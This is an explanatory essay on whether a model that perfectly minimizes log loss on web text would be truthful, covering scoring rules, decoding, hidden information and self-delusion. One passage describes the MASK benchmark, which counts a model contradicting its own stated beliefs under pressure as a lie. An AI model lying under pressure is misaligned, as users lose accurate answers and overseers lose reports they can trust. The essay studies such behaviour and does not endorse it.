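# Whether a perfect minimizer of log loss on web text would be truthful

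## Log loss, web text and what truthful means

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. They usually measure success by log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the text that occurred. A lower loss means better predictions. Log loss does not depend on whether the text is true, and web text contains many false statements.

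Models trained to minimize log loss on web text give some answers that are fluent, plausible and wrong. Would a model with the lowest possible log loss still give such answers? Nobody can build that model, but the question matters for existing models because much of the work on them aims to lower log loss. That work should gradually remove these false answers if they occur because the loss is still too high, but something else has to change if even the ideal model would give them.

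### Tokens and log loss

Models handle text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation of a model with downloadable weights, describes a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer string is split into several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. At each point in a text, the model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

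The example below uses the sentence "Broken mirrors bring bad luck" and, for simplicity, treats each word as one token. The probabilities are invented, but they follow a typical pattern in which the first word is hard to guess and the last is nearly certain.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| mirrors | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| bring | 0.2 | 1.61 |
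| bad | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| luck | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The right-hand column adds up to about 16.04, so the log loss on this sentence is 3.21 per token. If the writer had instead continued "bring no luck at all", and the model had given "no" a probability of 0.02, that token would have added 3.91 to the total, whereas "bad" added 0.51. The superstition scores better than the denial only because the model gave it a higher probability.

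A single sentence is a poor test, so the quantity of interest is an average over all the text a model might meet. To define that average, theorists treat the training text as a sample from an idealized probability distribution p, the data distribution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the loss of a model p̂ as

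L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p.

The distribution p is a convenient simplification, because the web is a particular collection of documents and developers decide which parts of it to use and how often. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, they drew 45% of the training text from a web collection and 30% from books, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Wikipedia made up 1%, which was enough to go through it more than three times, while a quarter of the book collection went unused. A different mix would give a different p, and presumably a different share of false statements.

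### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model trained only on this prediction task. Given a question, it continues the text as a page containing that question might, perhaps with an answer and perhaps with five more questions. It outputs probabilities, so generating text also requires a rule for choosing each token. Sampling draws a token at random according to its probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. The choice affects truthfulness. If each answer is a single token, and the model gives a true answer a probability of 0.7 and a false one 0.3, it will sometimes state the false answer under sampling but never under greedy decoding.

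In post-training, developers train the base model further, on examples of good answers or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer, until it behaves like an assistant. One aim is to reduce falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which post-training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But post-training also moves the model's probabilities away from those of web text, so an assistant's errors are indirect evidence about log loss, and a base model's errors are better evidence.

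### Truthful, honest, informative

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. It counts an answer as truthful if and only if the answer avoids asserting a false statement. A claim has to be literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even if astrologers accept it. "I don't know", "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks all count as truthful, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful.

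A model that declined to answer every question would be truthful but useless, so Lin and colleagues also score whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. A more informative answer can be less likely to be true. Someone unsure of a colleague's birthday can say "30 September", which is informative but probably false, or "some time in autumn", which is less informative but much more likely to be true.

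An honest speaker says what he believes, while a truthful one says nothing false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football linesman who does his best to report whether a player was offside but sometimes gets it wrong. He is always honest, but he is not truthful when he makes a wrong call. Conversely, a liar with mistaken beliefs can say something true by accident.

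Testing a model's honesty requires knowing what it believes as well as what it states. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer a model's belief by asking about a fact several times in neutral terms and checking that the answers agree. They then ask again under pressure to say something different, and count a contradiction as a lie. This method assumes that the model has a stable answer to contradict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. This is a serious problem for a base model, whose answers shift with the kind of page it is continuing. Truthfulness is more workable here because testing it requires only the statement and the facts.

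Applying this definition of truthfulness still takes care. When a base model continues a vampire novel, the text it produces is not a claim about vampires. The definition fits best when the preceding text makes clear that someone is sincerely asking about the real world.

### What "perfect" can mean

A model could have the lowest possible loss on the data distribution, the lowest possible loss on the finite sample of text used in training, or the lowest loss of any model with the same design. These three cases have different consequences for truthfulness.

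The lowest loss on the data distribution is not zero. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the point with an omniscient predictor, which has complete knowledge of the process that generates the text and still cannot tell in advance which of several possible words will come next. What remains is the entropy of the text itself. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimates it by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a curve to their final losses:

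L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 represents the loss of an ideal predictor. The term in N is the penalty for limited model size, and the term in D is the penalty for limited text and training steps. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two penalties are about 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss is roughly 1.94. The constant is an extrapolation, and it applies to one mixture of text, tokenized in one way. Roughly, then, the question is whether fluent falsehood would disappear as the loss fell from 1.94 to 1.69 or would remain.

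A model could reach the lowest loss on the training sample by memorizing it. Wherever a run of preceding tokens occurs only once in the sample, the model would put all its probability on the token that followed. It would do badly on new text, where a single token to which it gave probability zero would make the loss infinite. It might still do well on truthfulness, since Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that only recites training documents makes no errors if the documents contain none, though it fails to estimate the distribution. In practice, training does not normally reach this minimum, because developers typically make a single pass through most of the text.

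Finally, there is the best that a given architecture can do, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues use the example of the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose a text is equally likely to read "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" or "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". The first word determines whether "her" or "his" is correct, but the model can use only the words "out of" to predict which comes next. The best it can do is give each a probability of one half, and half of its completions will be wrong.

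From here on, "perfect minimizer" means a model with the lowest possible loss over the whole data distribution and no limit on size or computation, unless stated otherwise. Kalai and colleagues note that reaching this loss would take a prohibitive amount of training data.

### Three diagnoses of fluent falsehood

When a model states something false in good prose, the cause may be the objective (log loss), the data, or that the model falls short of the perfect minimizer. A model can fall short because it was trained on too little text, it is too small, or its training ended at a poor solution.

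When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the training objective rewards because it is likely in the training text. Producing it took both a repeated falsehood in the data and an objective that rewards repetition, so the example can't settle which is to blame. People wrote the superstition down repeatedly, and if they had written only about broken glass, log loss would have favoured that answer. But plenty of pages also explain that the belief is a superstition, and a training method that scored truth could have made better use of the same text.

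A model can give a wrong birthday even if nobody has ever published that date. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The training text contains so many sentences with a name and a birthday that the form is easy to learn, but the date itself can't be worked out from anything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the task to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but a model can learn an arbitrary, rare fact only if it appears in the text often enough. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears often.

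Lin and colleagues attribute a multiplication error to yet another source, poor generalization from the training data. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, but the correct answer is 152,643. There is no popular misconception about this product for a model to copy, and multiplication follows a rule, so a model can in principle work out products it has never seen.

A later experiment shows how such a failure can arise in training. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the model got fewer than 1% of the products right. It learned the digits at either end but not the middle ones, and a larger network failed on the same digits. When they trained the same small architecture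 with the intermediate steps written out at first and gradually removed, it got 100% right. The small network therefore had enough capacity for the solution, but ordinary training did not find it. Researchers disagree about why. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) attributes the failure to the way the problem is laid out for the model, and reports perfect results from a quite different design with only 321 parameters.

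The remedy depends on why a model makes false statements. If the data are at fault, developers should filter out false text or mark it as unreliable. If the objective is at fault, they need a training signal that rewards truth, or at least one that penalizes a confident error more than an admission of ignorance. If the model falls short of the optimum, more text, larger models and better training should help, with a database or a calculator where those are not enough. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another; for example, removing every superstition from a corpus would not supply the birthdays of the many people whose birthdays it lacks.

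The advice conflicts most sharply over scale. Larger models fit their training text more closely, and Lin and colleagues reasoned that this should make errors like the wrong multiplication product rarer and answers like the seven years of bad luck for breaking a mirror more common.

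## Proof that the optimum copies the data, falsehoods included

A short proof shows that a perfect minimizer of log loss gives every continuation exactly the probability it has in the data distribution. If 60% of the answers people write to some question are false, the minimizer will answer that question falsely 60% of the time when it samples its answers.

### Entropy plus divergence

Written out as a sum over all possible texts x, the expected log loss of a model p̂ is

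L(p̂) = −Σ p(x) log p̂(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits the loss into two parts:

L(p̂) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p̂(x)]

The first sum is the entropy of the text, H(p). It does not depend on the model, so training cannot change it. The constant 1.69 in the Chinchilla formula is an estimate of this entropy per token. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to the model, D(p‖p̂), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. Minimizing log loss therefore means minimizing this divergence.

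The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model equals p. The proof uses the fact that ln u is at most u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = p̂(x)/p(x), and summing over the texts that have positive probability under p, gives

−D(p‖p̂) = Σ p(x) ln [p̂(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [p̂(x)/p(x) − 1] = Σ p̂(x) − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the model's probabilities for these texts add up to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if the first inequality is an equality, which requires p̂(x) = p(x) for every text that can occur. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the model assigns probability 0 to every other text. Therefore p is the unique minimizer.

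If E is the set of texts that contain an error, a model that samples whole texts produces an error with probability p̂(E), which at the minimum equals p(E), the share of erroneous texts in the data. Kalai and colleagues mostly study the case where p(E) is zero, so the optimal model makes no errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a write-up of a lecture by Kalai, treats error-free text as an unrealistic assumption that is useful for showing that noise in the data is not the only source of hallucinations. When the text does contain errors, the optimal model reproduces them at the same rate. Kalai and colleagues list this under "garbage in, garbage out" and consider it too obvious to need a formal treatment.

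### Strictly proper scoring rules

Statisticians knew this property of log loss decades before anyone trained a model on the web. A method of scoring probability forecasts is proper if stating the true probabilities gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report whose journal version followed in 2007, credit the logarithmic score to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. They link it to Shannon entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence, the two quantities discussed above. They count a higher score as better, whereas most later work treats the score as a loss (*Proper scoring rules for estimation*, 2025), but this only changes the sign.

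Gneiting and Raftery write that proper scoring rules encourage a forecaster to be honest, but this honesty concerns only the outcome being scored. If a weather forecaster's score depends on whether it rains, her best policy is to state the real chance of rain. If her score depends instead on whether tomorrow's newspaper reports rain, and the newspaper is sometimes wrong, her best policy is to state the chance that the newspaper will report rain, mistakes included. A language model in training is in the second position, because the outcome it is scored on is a piece of writing.

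Other strictly proper scores give the same result. The Brier score, based on squared differences between forecast and outcome, and the spherical score, based on the angle between the two sets of probabilities, are also strictly proper, so their optimum is also p. Unlike these scores, log loss depends only on the probability of the text that actually occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that log loss became standard for language models because the other two scores need the probabilities of all possible outcomes, and there are too many possible documents to add up. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring one token at a time. Models they trained this way often translated and summarized better, but a perfect minimizer of either score would repeat the same falsehoods as a perfect minimizer of log loss.

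### From tokens to documents

The proof so far treats a whole document as one outcome, whereas a language model predicts one token after another. The chain rule of probability connects the two. Because a document's probability is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the divergence:

D(p‖p̂) = Σ over t of E[ D( p(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ‖ p̂(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ) ]

For each position t, the term inside the brackets compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the true ones, given a particular run of preceding tokens. The expectation averages over the runs that occur in the data, each weighted by how often it occurs. (A special token marks the end of a document, so documents of different lengths cause no difficulty.)

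None of these terms can be negative, so the total is zero only if the model's probabilities match the data's after every sequence of tokens that can occur. Multiplying those probabilities gives the data's probability for the whole document. Shao and colleagues use the same argument to show that scoring single tokens with any strictly proper rule leads to the data's distribution over documents.

A base model that perfectly minimizes log loss therefore gives answers with the same distribution as the text that follows the question in the data. This distribution depends on everything before the answer, including the style of the page and any clue to who is writing, so a small change in wording can change how often the answer is false.

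### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a web page contains the question "How much of our brain do we use?" and that the next token is always one of three answers. In this invented example, the next token is "ten per cent", which is false, 60% of the time, "all of it", which is true, 35% of the time, and "hard to say" 5% of the time. The table gives the expected log loss of four models on this answer in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

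| Model | False | True | Noncommittal | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the data | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Gives each answer the same probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Mostly tells the truth | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.98 |
| Never gives the false answer | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Infinite |

The first model's expected loss is 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.35 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.82 nats. This is the entropy of the three answers, so no model can have a lower loss. The mostly truthful model gives the false answers a low probability, which adds 0.60 × 3.00 to its loss. Its total of 1.98 nats exceeds the minimum by 1.16, which is its divergence from the data. Its loss is even higher than that of the model that gives all three answers equal probability.

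The last model has infinite loss because it gives probability zero to an answer that occurs. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, criticize log loss for this, because it lets a small amount of noisy or invalid text greatly change a model's behaviour. However, the loss grows slowly before the probability reaches zero. Every tenfold cut in the probability of the false answer adds about 1.38 nats, so a model could make that answer very rare with a finite, though considerable, increase in loss.

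The infinite penalty is specific to log loss. The Brier score gives a milder penalty but ranks the three models in the same order. In Shao and colleagues' version, where higher is better, the model that copies the data scores 0.485, the mostly truthful model scores −0.12, and the model that never gives the false answer scores −0.235.

Something similar happens in real data. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news articles used to train summarization systems, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text they were meant to summarize. One headline said a Microsoft upgrade would be available on Thursday, but the text did not mention a day. The journalist presumably knew the day. A model that matched this data perfectly would add a weekday just as often, even when nothing in the text indicated the right one, so some of its headlines would be false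 even if every headline in the collection were true.

### Sampling and greedy decoding

The 60% error rate applies when the model samples its answer. With greedy decoding it would be 100%, since the false answer is the most likely one.

If the two figures are swapped, so that the web gives the true answer 60% of the time and the false one 35%, the lowest possible loss is still 0.82 nats, and the perfect minimizer copies the new figures. It gives the false answer 35% of the time if it samples, but always gives the true answer with greedy decoding. The model and its loss are the same under both decoding rules, so a claim about how truthful the perfect minimizer would be is incomplete without the decoding rule.

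Developers can also choose settings between these two with a number called temperature, where 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged and 0 amounts to greedy decoding, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The false answer's share then rises from 60% to 74% in the original example, but falls from 35% to 25% in the swapped one. Lower temperatures thus make the majority's answer more likely, which helps only when that answer is true. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that greedy and low-temperature decoding amplify false associations from training.

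Greedy decoding can also give a false answer when most people give the true one. The example doesn't show this because it treats each answer as a single token. Suppose 60% of people give the true answer, half of them writing "all of it" and half "the whole brain", while 35% give the false answer, always starting with "ten". The first token is then "ten" with probability 0.35, while "all" and "the" each have probability 0.30, so greedy decoding picks "ten" and continues with the false answer.

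Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. It is not sufficient, as proved above, because a lie that people repeat often enough becomes probable. To support the claim that it is not necessary, Lopez-Paz writes that a model optimized only for likelihood will discount rare events in favour of generic continuations. That is a fair description of greedy decoding, but the perfect minimizer gives a rare event exactly the probability it has in the data. If one report in a thousand is about a lottery winner, one in a thousand of the minimizer's samples will be too, on average.

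The effect of decoding on existing models can be small. *MemoReason* (2026), a study of how remembered facts affect a model's reasoning, reports that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 69.67% of factual questions correctly with greedy decoding and 69.42% when sampling at a temperature of 0.5. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about images hallucinated in 34% of cases with greedy decoding and in 35% and 38% with two kinds of sampling. These models may have put nearly all their probability on one answer, which they would then give with either method. Since OLMo-3-7B-Instruct is a post-trained model, its result is weak evidence about base models.

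### Models close to the minimum

No real model reaches the minimum, but the result holds approximately for models close to it. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which Kang and Hashimoto use to relate log loss to how easily one can tell a model's text from human text. If the divergence between two distributions is D nats, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). A model within 0.01 nats of the minimum on the brain question must therefore give the false answer a probability within about 0.07 of the original 0.60, so it would still be wrong more than half the time.

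But training lowers the average loss over all text, and any one question contributes very little to that average. Suppose the brain question precedes one token in a million. A model that gave the table's mostly truthful answers to this question and matched the data everywhere else would have an average loss only 0.00000116 nats above the minimum. The estimate in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* puts Chinchilla about 0.24 nats above the minimum. With a gap that large, the average loss puts no useful limit on how a model answers one rare question, though it limits behaviour more tightly on patterns that recur across a large share of the text.

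Greedy decoding is even more fragile. If a question's true answer appears on the web 51% of the time and a false one 49%, a model that swaps these two figures has a loss on that question only 0.0008 nats above the minimum. But greedy decoding from that model always gives the false answer instead of the true one it would give with the perfect minimizer.

### Prompts outside the data

The chain-rule formula averages only over runs of tokens that occur in the data. If a prompt has probability zero under p, the true probability of the next token is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Kalai and colleagues therefore define completions only for prefixes with positive probability. Two models that agree on all web text could both be perfect minimizers even if only one answers such a prompt truthfully.

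How many prompts have probability zero depends on what p means. If p covers only the pages that exist, most long conversations with an assistant have probability zero, since nobody has written those exact words before. If p covers everything that people might plausibly have written, hardly any sensible prompt does. The proof then applies to nearly every question, but the true probabilities after a new prompt depend on what people would have written, which no one can look up.

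Real models have trouble even with prompts that are rare but have nonzero probability. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They suggest that this exact question may be unlikely in the training data, and that some models answer it wrongly. The web is presumably full of more familiar versions that compare equal weights of other materials, so a model could easily carry over the wrong pattern.

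### The minimizer on a finite sample

Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, applies the same proof to the finite training sample. The loss is again an entropy plus a divergence, but the divergence is now from the sample's frequencies, so a model with no limits minimizes the loss by memorizing the sample.

Suppose the brain question appears ten times in the training text, seven times with the false answer and three times with the true one. The minimizer on this sample gives the false answer a probability of 0.7, the true one 0.3 and "hard to say" zero. If the question appears only once, the minimizer always repeats the answer given there, so it is truthful on that question only if that answer is true. If the question does not appear at all, the loss does not constrain the minimizer's answer.

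Existing models answer new questions, often correctly, and something other than the training loss must account for this. Pham attributes it to the model's design, its limited capacity and the way developers optimize it, all of which keep it from just reproducing the sample. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) studies the role of optimization in a simplified model with far more parameters than it needs. Many parameter settings then fit the training text equally well, and the training procedure determines which of them the model ends up near. In this setup the loss approaches the entropy of the sample but never reaches it, because the function that turns the model's outputs into probabilities never gives exactly zero.

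In a simpler example from Lopez-Paz, a model trained to add three-digit binary numbers can reach zero loss and still fail on four-digit ones. It may have memorized a table of sums or learned a procedure that works for three digits but not for more. Either would have the same training loss as real addition.

The gap between the sample and p can close as the amount of text grows. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) proves that the best-fitting model in a given family approaches the member closest to p, provided that the texts are independent draws from p and training finds the best fit. The second condition is doubtful for neural networks, as the paper acknowledges, because training may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

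If a family of models can't represent the data distribution exactly, the member with the lowest log loss need not copy the data. Kang and Hashimoto fit a single bell curve to points that form two separate clusters. Log loss heavily penalizes giving either cluster a negligible probability, so the best-fitting curve covers both and peaks between them, where there are hardly any points. A language model that is too simple for its data could likewise favour statements that almost nobody wrote, some of them false.

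### What "the distribution of web text" leaves out

The condition that texts are independent draws does not hold for the web either. People copy pages, quote each other and repeat the same story for years. Ten pages that say we use ten per cent of our brains may all go back to one article, but each copy left in the training text counts separately towards the log loss. The web also changes, so the most common continuation when developers collected the text may not be the most common when someone asks the question.

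The error rate also depends on the mixture of sources. Suppose that, in the invented example, five of every seven occurrences of the brain question are on forum pages, which give the false answer 80% of the time, and the other two are in reference works, which give it 10% of the time. Overall, the false answer then appears 60% of the time. If developers changed the mixture so that each source supplied half of the occurrences, that share would fall to 45%, and so would the error rate of a perfect minimizer that samples its answers.

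### Why the objective and the data are one cause here

Suppose new research showed that we use only ten per cent of our brains. The true and false answers in the example would swap, but the existing web pages and every loss in the table would stay the same. The model that copies the data would still have the lowest loss, although its error rate would fall from 60% to 35%.

So for the perfect minimizer, "the objective caused the falsehood" and "the data caused the falsehood" describe the same fact. As with the seven years of bad luck, the minimizer repeats a falsehood only because copying the data minimizes the objective and the data contains that falsehood.

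A model's loss on a text is therefore a poor guide to whether the text is true. In Gigaword, headlines with added facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for those that followed from the text, and Kang and Hashimoto used this difference to drop the highest-loss examples during training. On the brain question, the same method would discard the noncommittal answers first and then the true ones, because the perfect minimizer's loss is 3.00 nats on "hard to say", 1.05 on the true answer and 0.51 on the false one. Even in summarization, the difference is unreliable. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that noisy examples had only marginally higher loss than clean ones, and that Kang and Hashimoto's method often failed to tell them apart.

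## Arguments about whose knowledge the optimum expresses

Even if every statement on the web were true, the perfect minimizer could still give a user false answers. It would write only texts that could appear on such a web, but the truth of many sentences depends on who writes them, and the model is given only the text, not the identity of its writer.

### Hidden information

Thousands of people could write a sentence like "My friend Anna's birthday is 14 March", each about a different Anna, and each would presumably get the date right. In the data distribution, the words "My friend Anna's birthday is" are therefore followed by every date in roughly equal shares, and the perfect minimizer assigns the dates those same probabilities. When a user types these words about her own friend, the date the model generates is right about once in 365 times.

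Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, describes the general mechanism. Behaviour cloning means training a model to make recorded human actions as likely as possible, and predicting web text is the same method with writing as the action. The people in the recordings usually know things that the recordings leave out. If h stands for this hidden information, the probability of a text x, given the words before it, is

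P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over all possible h.

Sampling from P(x) is therefore equivalent to drawing h at random from P(h) and then writing as someone who had observed it. In the example, h is Anna's birthday, P(h) is 1/365 for each date, and P(x | h) is 1 for the right date and 0 for the others. The model in effect picks a birthday at random and then states it as confidently as a friend of Anna's would.

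Admitting ignorance would be truthful, but people who don't know a friend's birthday rarely write about it. Suppose that one writer in a hundred completes a sentence about their friend Anna's birthday with "a date I can never remember" and the rest give the right date. A perfect minimizer that samples its answers then admits ignorance 1% of the time, gives the right date 0.3% of the time and gives a wrong one 98.7% of the time. A model that admitted ignorance 99% of the time would be far more truthful, but its expected loss on this completion would be 10.40 nats instead of 5.90. Greedy decoding hardly helps, because it gives the most common birthday for every friend named Anna.

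Such a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since each date has a probability of 1/365 and is right 1/365 of the time. Gao calls the model miscalibrated, but the overconfidence is in the text, which states a single date without any doubt. Software that read the probabilities could detect the guess, but a user who sees only the finished sentence can't. Gao considers this the worst part of the problem, because a developer who forgets to supply some piece of context gets no warning.

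But if a name refers to only one person and the data distribution includes pages that give her birthday, the perfect minimizer gives the right date because those pages agree. A real model may still get the date wrong because its finite training text contains no such page. Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem about such errors.

In principle, developers could remove the problem by putting everything the writer knew into the prompt. Gao thinks this is impractical because people leave so much unstated. There can also be a mismatch when the model has abilities the writers lack. If people in the training data use a calculator whenever they multiply large numbers, a model that copies them will use one equally often, even if it could do the multiplication unaided.

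*The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) gives a small example in which hidden information misleads an ideal predictor. A sequence of zeros and ones comes either from a source that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 or from a fair coin. If the sequence has alternated so far, the predictor assigns some probability π to the alternating source, and therefore (1 + π)/2 to another alternation, which is 95% when π is 0.9. If the coin produced the sequence by luck, the real chance is 50%. A higher temperature would bring the 95% closer to 50%, but it would also cause more errors whenever the source really was the alternating one, since it adds no information about which source produced the sequence.

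This theorem covers only cases where the coin is the source. Nine in ten sequences that look like this one come from the alternating source, and the 95% is exactly right on average across all such sequences. Likewise, in Anna's case, the perfect minimizer makes the best possible forecast for the whole group of people who might have written those words, but the user wants to know about one member of that group.

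### When a model treats its own guess as evidence

After the model has written "14 March" as Anna's birthday, it predicts the text that would follow, and people who write down a friend's birthday usually know it. If 99% of these people say they are sure when asked, the perfect minimizer will also say it is sure 99% of the time, even though its date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It may also add details that follow from the date, such as Anna's star sign.

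Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call it a self-delusion when a model treats its own choice as evidence of what an expert knew. They explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. The model predicts the expert perfectly. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens one, it predicts the prize with certainty. But if the model itself picks the box by sampling, it still predicts the prize with certainty, and half the time it gets the frog.

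The error comes from treating an action as an observation. When the expert opens box 1, that is evidence that the prize is there, because the expert's knowledge caused the choice. When the model opens box 1, nothing about the prize caused the choice, so it is no evidence at all. Statisticians call a choice made from outside in this way an intervention and write it do(a). If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards, the two ways of updating are

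P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The second formula omits the factor P(a | θ), which is the evidence about θ that the action would provide if an informed person had chosen it. In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are interventions. But a model trained on web text learns to treat every earlier token as written by the page's author, so it learns only the first formula.

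The extra factor can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitated this expert and treated its own choices as observations settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of them it played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. It did not switch because each choice of that machine multiplied the machine's odds of being the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss multiplied those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so even a losing round doubled them. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up on the best machine in all three runs.

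Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give an example closer to ordinary use. Someone asks a model about a research paper, and the model, unsure who wrote it, guesses "Maxwell". The model then takes its own text as evidence that Maxwell is the author and builds on the guess. They stress that even a perfect predictor does this, so neither a larger model nor more training text of the same kind would help.

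A base model has had no reason to learn which words are its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading their own writing and that of other models. The base version of OLMo-3 32B showed essentially no difference. After the first stage of post-training, the model was more certain when reading its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. This shows that post-trained models can tell the two apart to some extent, but not that they discount their earlier guesses. Greater certainty about the next token might even make them keep to a wrong guess.

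To correct this, Ortega and colleagues propose a different training method called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert will do, then samples its own action, which goes into the record. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what he would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave that action. Because the model samples its actions without access to the hidden fact, it learns that they carry no information about that fact. It still learns from observations in the usual way, by log loss on what actually happened.

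This correction requires an expert who is present during training. Finished web pages can't replace the expert, because once the model writes a date that differs from the one on the page, the rest of the page no longer fits. Ortega and colleagues describe learning the correction from recordings alone as an open problem. The correction also doesn't change the model's first guess. A model trained this way on birthdays would still name a random date, because it imitates an expert who knows the date and names it. The correction would only stop the model from treating that date as settled.

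An experiment by Douglas and colleagues separates these two effects. They trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Part of the code was the same in every game, but five switches had a new secret setting each time, known to the experts but not available to the model. The model learned to predict that the lock would open after its own attempts, as it always had for the experts. Douglas and colleagues then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failures marked. The divergence between its forecast of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had learned how often it failed without learning the code.

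The delusion matters less when the prompt contains the fact the model would otherwise have to guess. If the user has pasted in the first page of the research paper, the model can copy the author's name from it.

### Why truth helps prediction

A lot of text depends more on facts than on anyone's opinion. For example, the figures in a harbour's tide log depend on the moon, whatever the harbour master believes about it, so a model that predicts them well must contain something equivalent to a correct account of the tides. By this argument, lowering the loss forces a model to track the truth. There is also evidence that existing models represent whether statements are true.

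Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, goes further and argues that predicting people can require more knowledge and skill than they have. For example, a web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by its two factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factorize it, which is much harder. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a scientific paper after running the experiment, but the model has to predict the results from the description of the method.

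Some readers objected in the comments that this describes the training task and leaves open what trained models are like. That is a fair point about existing models, which might never learn to factorize large numbers however much they are trained. But the conclusion does follow for the perfect minimizer, because it has no limit on computation. A number determines its factors, so the perfect minimizer would give the correct factors whenever the list does. The experimental result is a mixed case. Part of it may follow from known science, but the rest is hidden information, for which even the perfect minimizer can only give well-calibrated probabilities.

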